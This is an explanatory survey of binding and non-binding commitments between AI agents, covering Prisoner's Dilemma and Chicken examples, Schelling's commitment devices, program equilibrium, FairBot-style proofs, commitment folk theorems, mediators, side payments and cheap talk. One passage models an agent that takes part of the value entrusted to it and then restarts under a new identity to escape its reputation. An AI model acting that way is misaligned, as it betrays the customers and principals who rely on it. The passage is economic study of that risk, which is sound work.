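# Binding and non-binding commitments between AI agents: mechanism design and social choice

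## Games, promises and the kinds of commitment

An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. Most current agents use a large language model to plan. Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation that sets it to work. When agents of different principals deal with one another, they make commitments about what they will do. A commitment is binding if the agent cannot break it, or if an outside penalty would leave the agent worse off for breaking it. Economists worked out much of how binding and non-binding commitments affect negotiations between people, firms and governments, and computer scientists have since extended the work to software.

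*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, treats negotiation between a retailer's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent as a small step from current practice. Agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within fixed limits, though people still negotiate for the suppliers. Suppose the two agents agree that the supplier will hold factory capacity for the retailer, and that the retailer will buy from nobody else. A week later, another customer offers the supplier more for the capacity, and a rival supplier offers the retailer a lower price. If the agreement is not binding, both sides have reason to take the outside offers, and a deal that suited both collapses. A binding agreement would prevent this. But the supplier's agent could also bind itself, before talks open, never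 to sell below a high price, which would leave the retailer to pay that price or go without.

### One game, played two ways

Game theorists describe such a situation as a game, which consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of actions. A strategy is a player's plan for every situation it could face. In the table below, cooperating means keeping the agreement, and defecting means taking the outside offer. The supplier's payoff is listed first.

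| | Retailer cooperates | Retailer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Supplier defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the retailer cooperates, the supplier gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the retailer defects, the supplier gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore the supplier's dominant action, meaning the supplier does better by defecting whatever the retailer does. The same holds for the retailer, so both defect and get 1 each. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing only its own action. Yet both would be better off if both cooperated, so moving to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Mäler's *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, which went to John Nash, John Harsanyi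 and Reinhard Selten, gave trade wars and excessive pollution as examples of the same collective irrationality.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that the two players in this game already know everything about it, so better understanding or communication would not get them to cooperate. A bare promise to cooperate is cheap talk, a message that does not change the payoffs and binds nobody. Cheap talk can help in games where the players' interests overlap more, but here each player wants to defect even if it believes the other's promise.

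Taking turns does not help either. Suppose the retailer promises to cooperate if the supplier does, and the supplier then acts first. Once the supplier has cooperated, the retailer gets 3 by breaking its promise and 2 by keeping it, so a supplier that foresees this defects. This backward reasoning tests for subgame perfection, Selten's requirement that the players' strategies form an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches in play.

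In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the test adds nothing to what Nash equilibrium already implies. It matters more in Chicken, where two drivers head straight at each other. Swapping the 0 and the 1 in the table gives the payoffs for Chicken. Cooperating now means swerving and defecting means driving on, so two drivers who both drive on crash and get 0, while a driver who swerves alone gets 1. Neither action is dominant any more, because each driver wants to drive on if the other will swerve and to swerve if the other will drive on.

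Suppose one driver chooses first, and the second threatens to drive on regardless. If the first driver swerves in response, neither gains by changing plans, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. But the threat is not credible, because if the first driver drove on, the second would get 0 by carrying it out and 1 by swerving. Subgame perfection rules out equilibria that rest on such empty threats, leaving the opposite result, in which the first driver drives on and the second swerves.

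### Why giving up options can pay

A player who could bind itself to carry out the threat would reverse that result. Schelling's central point in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) is that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. If one driver visibly speeds up until stopping is impossible, only the other can still avoid the crash, and must yield.

In Schelling's main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000, and the seller knows both facts. Simply refusing to pay more is unconvincing, since the buyer would still gain at $19,000. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable, publicly recorded bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would now refuse it. The seller can only accept $16,000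 or lose the sale.

The bet is a commitment device, meaning something that makes a commitment binding. Schelling notes that it works only under certain conditions. The seller must be able to see the bet; otherwise the buyer gives up flexibility and gains nothing. The third party must be hard to reach, or the seller could offer them a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. And the seller must not have made a similar bet first. If the two negotiate by post and each signs a final demand before the other's letter arrives, they lock themselves into incompatible positions and there is no sale.

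Threats and promises need commitment devices for slightly different reasons. Some so-called threats only describe what the speaker would do anyway, as when a firm announces that it will match a competitor's price cut and already has reason to do so. A threat needs a commitment when the threatener would rather not carry it out when the time comes. Vague terms weaken such a threat, because once it has failed, both sides have an interest in finding a way out. A promise needs a commitment because the promiser may be tempted to cheat. Schelling notes that corporations have the "right" to be sued as well as the right to sue, an observation that also bears on software. Being open to lawsuits helps a firm, though it looks like a burden, because a firm that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow or sign a contract when nobody could rely on its word.

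In the turn-taking Prisoner's Dilemma, the retailer would gain 1 by breaking its promise (3 instead of 2), so any penalty above 1 that is sure to be imposed makes the promise binding. The supplier sees this and cooperates, so both get 2. The retailer ends up better off because it made one of its own options worse.

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, reserve the word "commitment" for undertakings that are impossible or costly to break, and call one credible when others believe it will hold. A binding commitment that nobody can verify will not persuade anyone, while a convincing bluff is credible without being binding. They also call the ability to commit credibly "dual-use". In the two games, this ability makes cooperation possible in one and lets a player win a contest of nerve in the other.

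### Kinds of commitment

Dafoe and colleagues sort commitments along three lines, and the differences change the result even in a game as small as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

A commitment is conditional if its content depends on what others do or commit to, and unconditional otherwise. An unconditional commitment to cooperate is useless in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the retailer binds itself to cooperate whatever the supplier does, the supplier defects to get 3 instead of 2, and the retailer gets 0. If the retailer instead binds itself to cooperate if and only if the supplier does, the supplier gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. In Chicken, by contrast, an unconditional commitment to drive on is enough to make the other player swerve, provided that player has not made the same commitment.

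Conditional commitments are harder to construct, as Dafoe and colleagues note, because they tie an agent to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. The retailer's condition makes sense if it can see the supplier's choice before acting. But if both players adopt the rule "cooperate if and only if the other does" and must act at the same moment, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rules, so something else has to determine which happens.

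Commitments may also be unilateral or multilateral. An agent can put a unilateral commitment into effect alone, whereas a multilateral one, such as a contract, takes effect only when several parties consent. The distinction is not sharp, because several unilateral conditional commitments can add up to a multilateral one. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact in the United States, in which each state commits to giving its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have made the same commitment.

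Commitment devices can also be soft or hard. A soft device changes the payoffs, for instance by a fine, but leaves the agent free to break its word and pay. A hard device removes the option, as when an invading army burns its boats. A soft device fails when the gain from defecting exceeds the penalty. In the table above, a fine of 1.5 holds the retailer to its promise, but not if a rival's offer raises that gain to 2. A hard device works however large the gain, but it leaves no way out of a commitment that turns out to be a mistake.

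According to Dafoe and colleagues, agents can make commitments binding through reputation, delegation to a trusted third party, contracts or hardware, or simply by moving first and making the move hard to reverse. Reputation works as collateral because an agent with a good name loses future business if it cheats.

### Choosing outcomes and choosing rules

So far the players have taken the game as given. Two neighbouring fields deal with the choice of the outcome and of the rules.

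Social choice theory studies how to turn several parties' preferences into one collective decision. A rule for doing this is called a social choice function, and voting is the familiar example. Even the small table shows why such a rule is needed. Mutual cooperation (2, 2) is a Pareto improvement on mutual defection (1, 1), so neither party would object to it. But Pareto comparisons cannot rank (2, 2) against (3, 0), because the supplier prefers (3, 0) and the other party prefers (2, 2). A rule that maximizes the total payoff picks (2, 2), as does one that maximizes the lowest payoff. A rule that lets the supplier decide picks (3, 0).

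Mechanism design starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested participants will produce it. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' messages, such as bids or votes, into an outcome. Designing one is often difficult because only the participants know their own preferences, and they may gain by misreporting them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the preferences are known and the remedy is simple. If a marketplace fines every defector 1.5, cooperation becomes the dominant action, because defecting against a cooperator yields 1.5 while cooperating yields 2, and defecting against a defector yields −0.5 while cooperating yields 0.

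All this assumes that the marketplace will collect the fine. If it earns fees from both traders, it may prefer to forgive a good customer, and traders who expect that will ignore the rule. The designer of a mechanism therefore has a commitment problem too. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites work on auctions by Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li, who found that many standard mechanisms become infeasible when a rational auctioneer can exploit what it learns, unless some further device binds the auctioneer. Participants must also be bound, because a vote settles little if the losing side can disregard the result.

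### What is particular to AI agents

Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations had no simple, universal way to make the kind of commitments he described. Software might provide one, because one program can read another before it acts. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with people, who get partial glimpses of one another's intentions through tone and expression, and fall back on contracts, treaties and audits. When programs can read each other's code, cooperation in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma can be an equilibrium, called a program equilibrium. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), a model's weights, a company's bylaws or a constitution could equally take the place of the code.

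Commercial practice is some way from this. Reid and colleagues list the opacity of the other side's agent as a basic risk of dealing across organisations, since neither party can normally inspect the other's design or current state. Even with access, a party could not be sure what the other's agent would do. Hadfield and Koh (2025) stress in *An Economy of AI Agents* that nobody can simply read off a language model's behaviour from the billions of numbers that make it up. Its owner may also change it after the inspection. A party could instead run a copy of the other agent and watch what it does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) treats this as closely related to commitment, with a player deciding whether to spend resources to let the *other* player commit. Because simulation takes resources, players may not use it even when they can.

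Many agents run on the same few models, so an agent may face a near-duplicate of itself. Hammond and colleagues describe the argument, which some decision theorists accept, that this similarity alone can justify cooperation: if the other agent will probably choose as I do, my cooperating is evidence that it will cooperate too. If the two choices match with probability *p*, then under the payoffs above cooperating yields 2*p* on average and defecting yields *p* + 3(1 − *p*), so cooperating does better once *p* exceeds three quarters. The opposing view is that one agent's choice does not cause the other's, and that defecting still yields 1 more whatever the other does. Neither argument relies on commitment. Reid and colleagues point out a separate problem with copying, which is that a flaw in one specification recurs in every instance of it.

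Agents also act faster than people can supervise them. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues report that later studies concluded trading algorithms had contributed to the fall but had not caused it. An agent can make a binding commitment for its principal in milliseconds, but undoing it takes the other side's cooperation or a legal dispute, both of which move at human speed.

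Reputation can substitute for a contract, but it may be weaker among agents than among people, because an owner can delete an agent that has cheated and start another under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either keep serving customers honestly or take part of the value entrusted to it and begin again from a damaged position. The agent stays honest as long as the future income it would lose, plus the cost of starting again, exceeds the amount it could take. Cheap new identities reduce that loss. A good reputation also increases the amount the agent could take, because it attracts larger sums. Requiring the agent to put up a stake that it forfeits for misconduct adds to the loss, but can also make honest business more expensive.

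Courts are not a ready substitute because, as Hadfield and Koh observe, AI agents lack the registered identity that lets people and firms sue and be sued. Schelling thought a promiser needed the "right" to be sued. As remedies, Hadfield and Koh discuss making a registered person or company answer for each agent, or giving agents legal personhood and assets that a court could seize.

Even an accountable owner may not get the behaviour it promised. Reid and colleagues describe a gap between specification and execution. A company can commit to fair dealing in good faith, but whether it deals fairly depends on how its agent interprets the instruction while running. A principal can also deliberately choose an agent that will behave differently from itself. Schelling noted that a negotiator with unchangeable instructions, or with incentives of its own, can hold out where the principal would give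 in. Practical limits restrict the temperament one can hire in a human negotiator. Hadfield and Koh argue that those limits are looser for AI agents, whose preferences a principal can in principle choose. They warn of a race in which each side picks its negotiator for advantage and the agents destroy the gains they were meant to divide.

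## What binding commitments can achieve in theory

### Committing first

In the simplest binding commitment, a player fixes its action unconditionally, shows it to the other player and waits for a reply. Economists call this Stackelberg leadership, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed markets where one firm sets its output before another. Suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus their combined output. If they choose simultaneously, each produces 4 in equilibrium, the price is 4 and each earns 16. A firm that can commit first does better by producing 6. The other firm's best reply is then 3, which lowers the price to 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower 9. The leader needs the commitment because, once the follower has settled on 3, the leader would earn more by cutting its output to 4.5. A follower that expected this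 cut would produce more than 3.

The leader gains by changing the other player's reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it can't, because defecting is the best reply to any unconditional commitment, including a commitment to choose between the two actions by coin toss. Even with the leader's best unconditional commitment, both players therefore defect, as they would have without it.

A conditional commitment, such as the retailer's promise to cooperate if and only if the supplier does, works because it makes the other side's payoff depend on what that side does. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of shops that advertise a price and promise to match any competitor's. Conditional commitments become difficult when both sides want to make them.

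### Promises that refer to each other

Two rules of the form "I cooperate if and only if you do" are satisfied whether both agents cooperate or neither does, while some other pairs of rules cannot both be satisfied. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, give the example of two people planning a holiday, where the first will go if and only if the second goes, and the second will go if and only if the first stays at home. Similarly, if two shops each promise to undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises.

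One way out is to specify what happens when the rules fail to settle on an outcome. Bastianello and Ismail give every player the worst payoff in the game in that case. With two players, any outcome that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself can then be an equilibrium. With four or more players, every outcome can be an equilibrium, even one that leaves some player with less than it could secure alone. This is because the players can choose rules that fail to settle on an outcome if any one player departs from them, which triggers the worst payoff for everyone. The result depends on this penalty, which somebody would have to impose in practice.

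The circle arises because each rule depends on the other side's *action*. The other way out, used by Kalai and colleagues, is to let a commitment depend only on the other side's *commitment*. A shop's advertisement then consists of a posted price and a rule for responding to the competitor's posted price. If the posted prices are $500 and $480 and both shops promise to match, each rule applies to a known price and both shops sell at $480. A promise to undercut whatever price the competitor ends up charging is inadmissible, because it does not specify a price for every advertisement the competitor might publish.

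### The code-matching program

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applied this approach to software. Each player submits a program to a computer that runs them all, and each program can read the others' text before it chooses an action. Submitting the program is the binding step, since a player cannot replace it after seeing the other's. The submitted programs form a program equilibrium if no player could gain by having submitted a different one. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz proposed a program that amounts to this:

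```
1  if my text is identical to the other program's text:
2      cooperate
3  otherwise:
4      defect
```

Line 1 compares the text of the two programs character by character. It does not run the other program or predict what it will do, so the comparison always finishes. If the texts match, line 2 applies, and the other program cooperates too because it contains the same instructions and makes the same comparison. Lines 3 and 4 apply to any program whose text differs at all, including programs that would have cooperated.

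If both players submit this program, each gets 2. If the supplier submits anything else, the retailer's program finds a difference and defects, which leaves the supplier with at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs alone, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a game played only once. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a player facing a program that always defects can do no better than defect.

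Tennenholtz extended the method to any finite game. Each player submits a program that contains a target action for every player and a list of punishments. If all the programs' texts match, everyone plays their target action. If one player's text differs, the others play whatever holds that player's payoff down as far as possible. No player can then gain by submitting a different program, provided that the target actions give each player at least the payoff the others could hold them down to. Any combination of payoffs that meets this condition can be an equilibrium, much as in the folk theorem for repeated games, but the game only has to be played once.

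Code matching is fragile because it depends on a program's exact text. Two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if one contains an extra space or is written in another programming language. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of acceptable partners, but it would cover only programs the programmer had thought of.

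### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues use proofs about a program's behaviour instead of comparing program texts. Their FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. These axioms apply to programs because logicians can translate statements about programs into statements about numbers. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

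The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each one's action seems to depend on a proof about the other's, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb settles which occurs. By this theorem, if an axiom system can prove the statement "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S itself.

1. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates and B the statement that the second does.
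2. From the code, if B has a proof then A is true, and if A has a proof then B is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part. So if "A and B" has a proof, both A and B are true.
4. The axioms are strong enough to prove step 3, since it follows from the code of the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore prove "A and B". Each program finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

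The argument does not require the two programs' texts to match, so FairBots in different programming languages cooperate, and in many cases so do FairBots that use different axioms. The outcome does depend on which action needs the proof. If a program instead cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, two copies of it defect against each other, even though this rule seems more generous. The proof uses the same five steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

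FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues constructed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, although it needs slightly stronger axioms for the second test.

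A real program cannot search for ever, so *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) covers a FairBot that stops after examining all proofs up to a maximum length. Two copies of it cooperate if the maximum is long enough, and defect if no proof fits within it. *Math for AI safety* lists the required length as an open problem, and without an answer nobody can say how much computation the method needs. The logic itself is reliable, since *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* provides computer-checked proofs for programs with limited search. A harder obstacle is that many agents run on large neural networks, and it may be impossible to prove anything useful about how these behave.

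### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also simulate its opponent to predict what the opponent will do. If two programs simulate each other, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this loop with a program that cooperates outright with some small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average at that probability. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that, and so on back to the start, so the two programs always cooperate.

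A program that always defects can exploit this slightly. It meets unconditional cooperation 5 per cent of the time, so it averages 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1, still well below the 2 it would get by cooperating. Simulation also works on programs that nobody can interpret, since it needs only their output.

The method does not extend easily to three players. Each program would have to simulate two others, which would each simulate two more, and the simulations would multiply faster than the 5 per cent chance could end them. A program could simulate just one randomly chosen player, but if it saw player 2 defect, it could not tell whether player 2 had defected first or was punishing player 3. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) solves both problems by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers. The stream determines how many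 layers of simulation a program runs, and each simulated program receives the stream with its first entries removed, so it runs fewer layers. The programs then behave like players in a repeated game who remember every earlier round. Any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

Cooper and colleagues proved that simulation cannot support all these outcomes without the shared stream. In their example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others nothing, unless both of them hire a lawyer, in which case all three get 9. Suppose one pirate's program defects three times in four. Each of the other two programs detects this at most three times in four, and they do so independently because they share no randomness. Both therefore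 hire the lawyer at most nine times in sixteen. The defector averages 10.75 against this punishment and more than 10 against any other, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium.

All these programs work only if each side can read or run the other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* relaxes this requirement by giving each program only partial information about its opponent, such as its model family. If the programs learn nothing, the players are back in the original game. In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) suggest writing each agent's strategy as ordinary source code and having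 a language model interpret the other side's. The language model may misread the code, so this approach lacks the certainty of a proof.

### The commitment folk theorem

Program equilibrium is one case of a more general result. Kalai and colleagues consider any commitment device that selects its owner's action according to the device the other player has chosen. For example, a lawyer can be such a device for a divorcing couple in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If each lawyer can recognise the other's type, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any alternative, and if both spouses hire one, they cooperate.

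Their theorem covers every game with two players and finitely many actions. For each such game, a single collection of commitment devices lets the players reach, in equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give each player at least as much as the other player could hold it to. The theorem assumes that each device can observe the other and that the players know each other's payoffs. Commitment is voluntary, so a player may instead simply choose an action, which the other player's device cannot see.

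The proof must cover games in which the best outcomes require the players to take turns. In one example, two players each choose to fight or relinquish. If both fight they get 2 each, if both relinquish they get nothing, and if only one fights it gets 10 and the other 0. Tossing a coin to decide who fights would give each 5 on average. If the players randomise separately, their best equal payoff is only 3.125 each, from fighting with probability 5/8, because they sometimes both fight or both relinquish. They therefore need a joint coin toss that neither can rig.

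Kalai and colleagues build the toss into the devices. Each player submits a plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans are identical, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the remainder to decide which action each player takes. Under the coin-toss plan, for example, 0.7 and 0.6 add to 1.3 and leave 0.3, which is below a half, so player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes. If one player picks its number at random, the remainder is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 whatever number the other submits, so the other cannot influence the toss. If the plans differ, both players use their fallback actions, which each has chosen to hold down the other's payoff. Here the fallback action is to fight, so a player who submits a different plan gets at most 2 instead of 5.

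The theorem extends to more players if those who carry out a punishment can coordinate it. Its assumption that commitment devices are visible is harder to relax. According to Kalai and colleagues, economists have disagreed about whether delegating to an agent affects the outcome at all when the other side cannot see the terms.

### When the parties have secrets

Negotiators usually know things about themselves that the other side does not, such as their costs or how long they can wait. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the result to this case, but only for payoffs that are also incentive compatible, meaning that no player would gain by misrepresenting what it knows. In some bargaining problems, no efficient outcome meets that condition.

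*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) removes the restriction by letting players commit to reveal information only under certain conditions. In its example, two countries dispute a territory, and the first does not know whether the second has a strong army. If the first country thinks the army is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and a strong opponent goes to war. The strong country could prevent the war by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover its weak point, which the first country could then attack. The strong country therefore keeps them out, and the two go to war even though both would prefer a settlement that reflected their true strength.

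A conditional commitment lets the strong country admit inspectors only if the first country has bound itself to accept the agreed division and not to attack. In the general construction, each player's device reveals that player's information and carries out the agreed plan if all the others have the matching device. If one player chooses a different device, the others share their information with each other and punish that player. They hide the information from the punished player because the punishment may work only if that player doesn't know it. Any feasible payoffs can then arise in equilibrium if each player, knowing its own private information, expects at least what it would get under punishment.

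The result requires disclosure to be verifiable, so that a player can stay silent but cannot lie. Di Giovanni and Clifton also give a version based on simulation, which does not require identical devices. Like Oesterheld's program, it can be exploited slightly. If the chance of unconditional cooperation at each step is 1 per cent, a deviator can gain at most about 2 per cent of the highest payoff in the game. In practice, an agent's code may contain the secret, so showing the code would reveal it. They suggest placing copies of the agents in a sealed environment where the copies can inspect each other but can report only what the commitments permit. They acknowledge that neither current AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency this requires.

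### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that acts, by a published rule, for the players who delegate to it. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such mediators in 2009. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator's rule can be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for the one who delegates if only one does. If the supplier delegates, the retailer gets 2 by delegating, 1 by defecting on its own and 0 by cooperating on its own. If the supplier does not delegate, the mediator defects for the retailer, which is what the retailer would have done anyway. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting alone, and is better when the other side delegates too.

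The players do not have to read each other's code, because the mediator only needs to know who has delegated. In games with more players, a mediator can also deter groups from leaving together, by defecting on behalf of the players who remain. But the players must rely on the mediator to follow its rule, and it may have a reason not to, just as the marketplace would rather forgive a good customer than fine it.

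A mediator with less power can achieve some of this. *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (Salcedo 2012) considers a lawyer for two prisoners who can arrange the order in which they meet the prosecutor and advise them, but cannot act for them. The lawyer picks the order at random and tells each prisoner to stay silent, unless the other has already confessed, in which case the advice is to confess. The prisoners learn nothing else, so one who hears "stay silent" does not know whether he is first or second. With the payoffs used so far, staying silent yields 2. Confessing yields 1 if he is first, because the other will then confess too, and 3 if he is second. Confessing therefore also averages 2, so cooperation is barely an equilibrium, and any larger temptation to confess would destroy it. This arrangement supports fewer outcomes than delegation does because the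 lawyer can use a punishment only against whoever moves first.

### Contracts with side payments

Contracts can also change the players' payoffs while leaving them free to choose their actions. Suppose the supplier and the retailer sign an enforceable contract under which either one pays 2 to the other if it defects. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| | Retailer cooperates | Retailer defects |
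|---|---|---|
| **Supplier cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Supplier defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each side now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Cooperation is therefore the dominant action, and neither side has to predict the other's behaviour or read its code. Any payment above 1 has this effect, because without it a player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator and loses 1 by cooperating with a defector. If both cooperate as expected, neither pays.

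The parties would not need a joint contract if each separately promised to pay the other 2 for cooperating. These promises produce the same table, because the payments cancel out when both cooperate. However, Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that players who can make binding offers will not always pay one another to behave efficiently, because they can also use such offers to bind themselves to their own advantage.

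*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates the point with an asymmetric version of Chicken. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 drives on** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The highest total payoff is 3, which the players reach if only player 1 swerves. But player 1 can promise to pay player 2 20 if that happens. Swerving would then leave player 1 with −19 if player 2 drives on, so player 1 prefers to drive on whatever player 2 does, and player 2 does best to swerve. Player 1 gets 2 instead of 1, the total falls to 2, and player 1 never pays anything. The promise works like the house buyer's bet in Schelling's example. When everybody can make unlimited offers at once, some games have only inefficient equilibria, even though they have an efficient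 one without offers.

Geffner and colleagues avoid this by making the offers small and gradual. In each round, every player may publicly add binding promises, up to a fixed limit, to pay other players or to destroy some of its own payoff. Another round follows only if everyone agrees; otherwise, the players choose their actions under the promises made so far. The limit is low enough that no single round of promises can eliminate the equilibrium the players would return to if talks broke down.

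In their example, two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, they get nothing. If they choose differently, each loses 2. If both choose B, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 loses 3. Player 1 could make both choosing B an equilibrium with a single offer to pay player 2 slightly more than 1 for choosing B, since player 2 would then lose less than the 2 it would lose by switching to A. But player 2 would still be worse off than if both chose A. If offers are limited to 1 per round, player 1 can instead promise 1 more in each of six rounds, after which both choose B and get payoffs of 4 and 3. If either player departs from this schedule, the talks end and both choose A.

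Geffner and colleagues proved that the procedure works in any finite game that has an equilibrium robust to small changes in payoffs. Starting from such an equilibrium, the players can divide the highest possible total payoff in any way that makes everyone better off, provided that the limit per round is small enough. A small limit means many rounds, which matters less to software than to people. The result shows that an efficient equilibrium exists, but Geffner and colleagues note that players need not find it. The threat that supports the equilibrium is also questionable. If talks stop after four rounds, the players would have to carry out their threat to choose A, even though B is also an equilibrium and would leave both better off, with payoffs of 6 and 1.

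### Who signs, and which agreement

The two-player contract assumed that both sides would sign, but with more parties, each may hope that the others will sign without it. Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson raised this objection in 2000 against the view that free bargaining always leads to efficient agreements. Suppose six firms would each gain 4 from a shared facility that costs 10, those who sign divide the cost equally, and nobody can keep the others from using it. If all six sign, each gains 4 − 1.67 = 2.33. But a firm that stays out while the other five sign gains the full 4. Firms therefore have reason to leave until only three remain, when one more departure would end the project.

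It is an equilibrium for exactly three firms to sign, but every firm would rather be one of the three that do not. If the firms cannot agree on who signs, and each signs independently with the same probability, that probability is about 20 per cent in equilibrium. At least three then sign about 9 per cent of the time, so the firms usually fail to build a facility that costs 10 and is worth 24 to them.

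A clause that makes the agreement void unless all six sign would solve this, because a firm that stays out then gets nothing. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, study contracts of this form, in which the players return to the original game if they do not agree. But the clause must also be binding, because if one firm refuses, the other five would each still gain 2 by going ahead without that firm. A firm that expects this will refuse. The folk theorems leave this problem out by assuming that the players have already committed to punish anyone who stays out.

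These theorems also don't determine which agreement the parties will reach. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they allow any feasible payoffs of at least 1 each, including mutual defection, equal shares of 2, and a deal in which one side gets 2.5 and the other 1. Each side prefers a different efficient deal, and two code-matching programs written for different deals will not match, so they will punish each other. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale takes place only if buyer and seller happen to sign the same one. They think the two are fairly likely to manage this if they can talk first, even though nothing they say is binding.

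## What talk and repetition can achieve without binding force

Parties who talk before they sign a contract can find out which contract the other has in mind, share facts that only one side knows, and announce what they intend to do. Economists analyse the last two uses of cheap talk separately, because the facts are fixed before anyone speaks, while speakers can still change their intentions afterwards.

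### Talking about private information

Suppose the retailer's agent knows next season's demand, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the supplier's agent must decide how much capacity to build. The supplier wants capacity to equal demand. The retailer wants 0.1 more, to guard against shortages. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the capacity it wants and the capacity it gets. This is a simple case of the model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), where an informed sender sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both.

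Exact reports don't work here. If the supplier believed them, a retailer expecting demand of 0.5 would report 0.6. If the supplier subtracted 0.1 from every report to correct for this, the retailer would report 0.7. Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk* that vague reports can work because the only exaggeration available may be too large to be tempting.

Suppose the retailer says "low" when demand is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The supplier builds for the average demand in the reported range, which is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A retailer with demand of exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, halfway between the two, so it does not care which it says. It prefers 0.15 when demand is lower and 0.65 when demand is higher, so it has no reason to lie and the supplier can believe what it says.

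The closer the two sides' interests are, the more precise their messages can be. According to Wolitzky's course notes, *Lecture 4* (2024), each range in this kind of example must be longer than the one below it by four times the difference between what the two sides want. A difference of 0.1 allows two messages, 0.05 allows three and 0.01 allows seven. At 0.25 or more, only one message is possible, so it conveys no information. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that equilibria of this form exist, but the theorem is correct.

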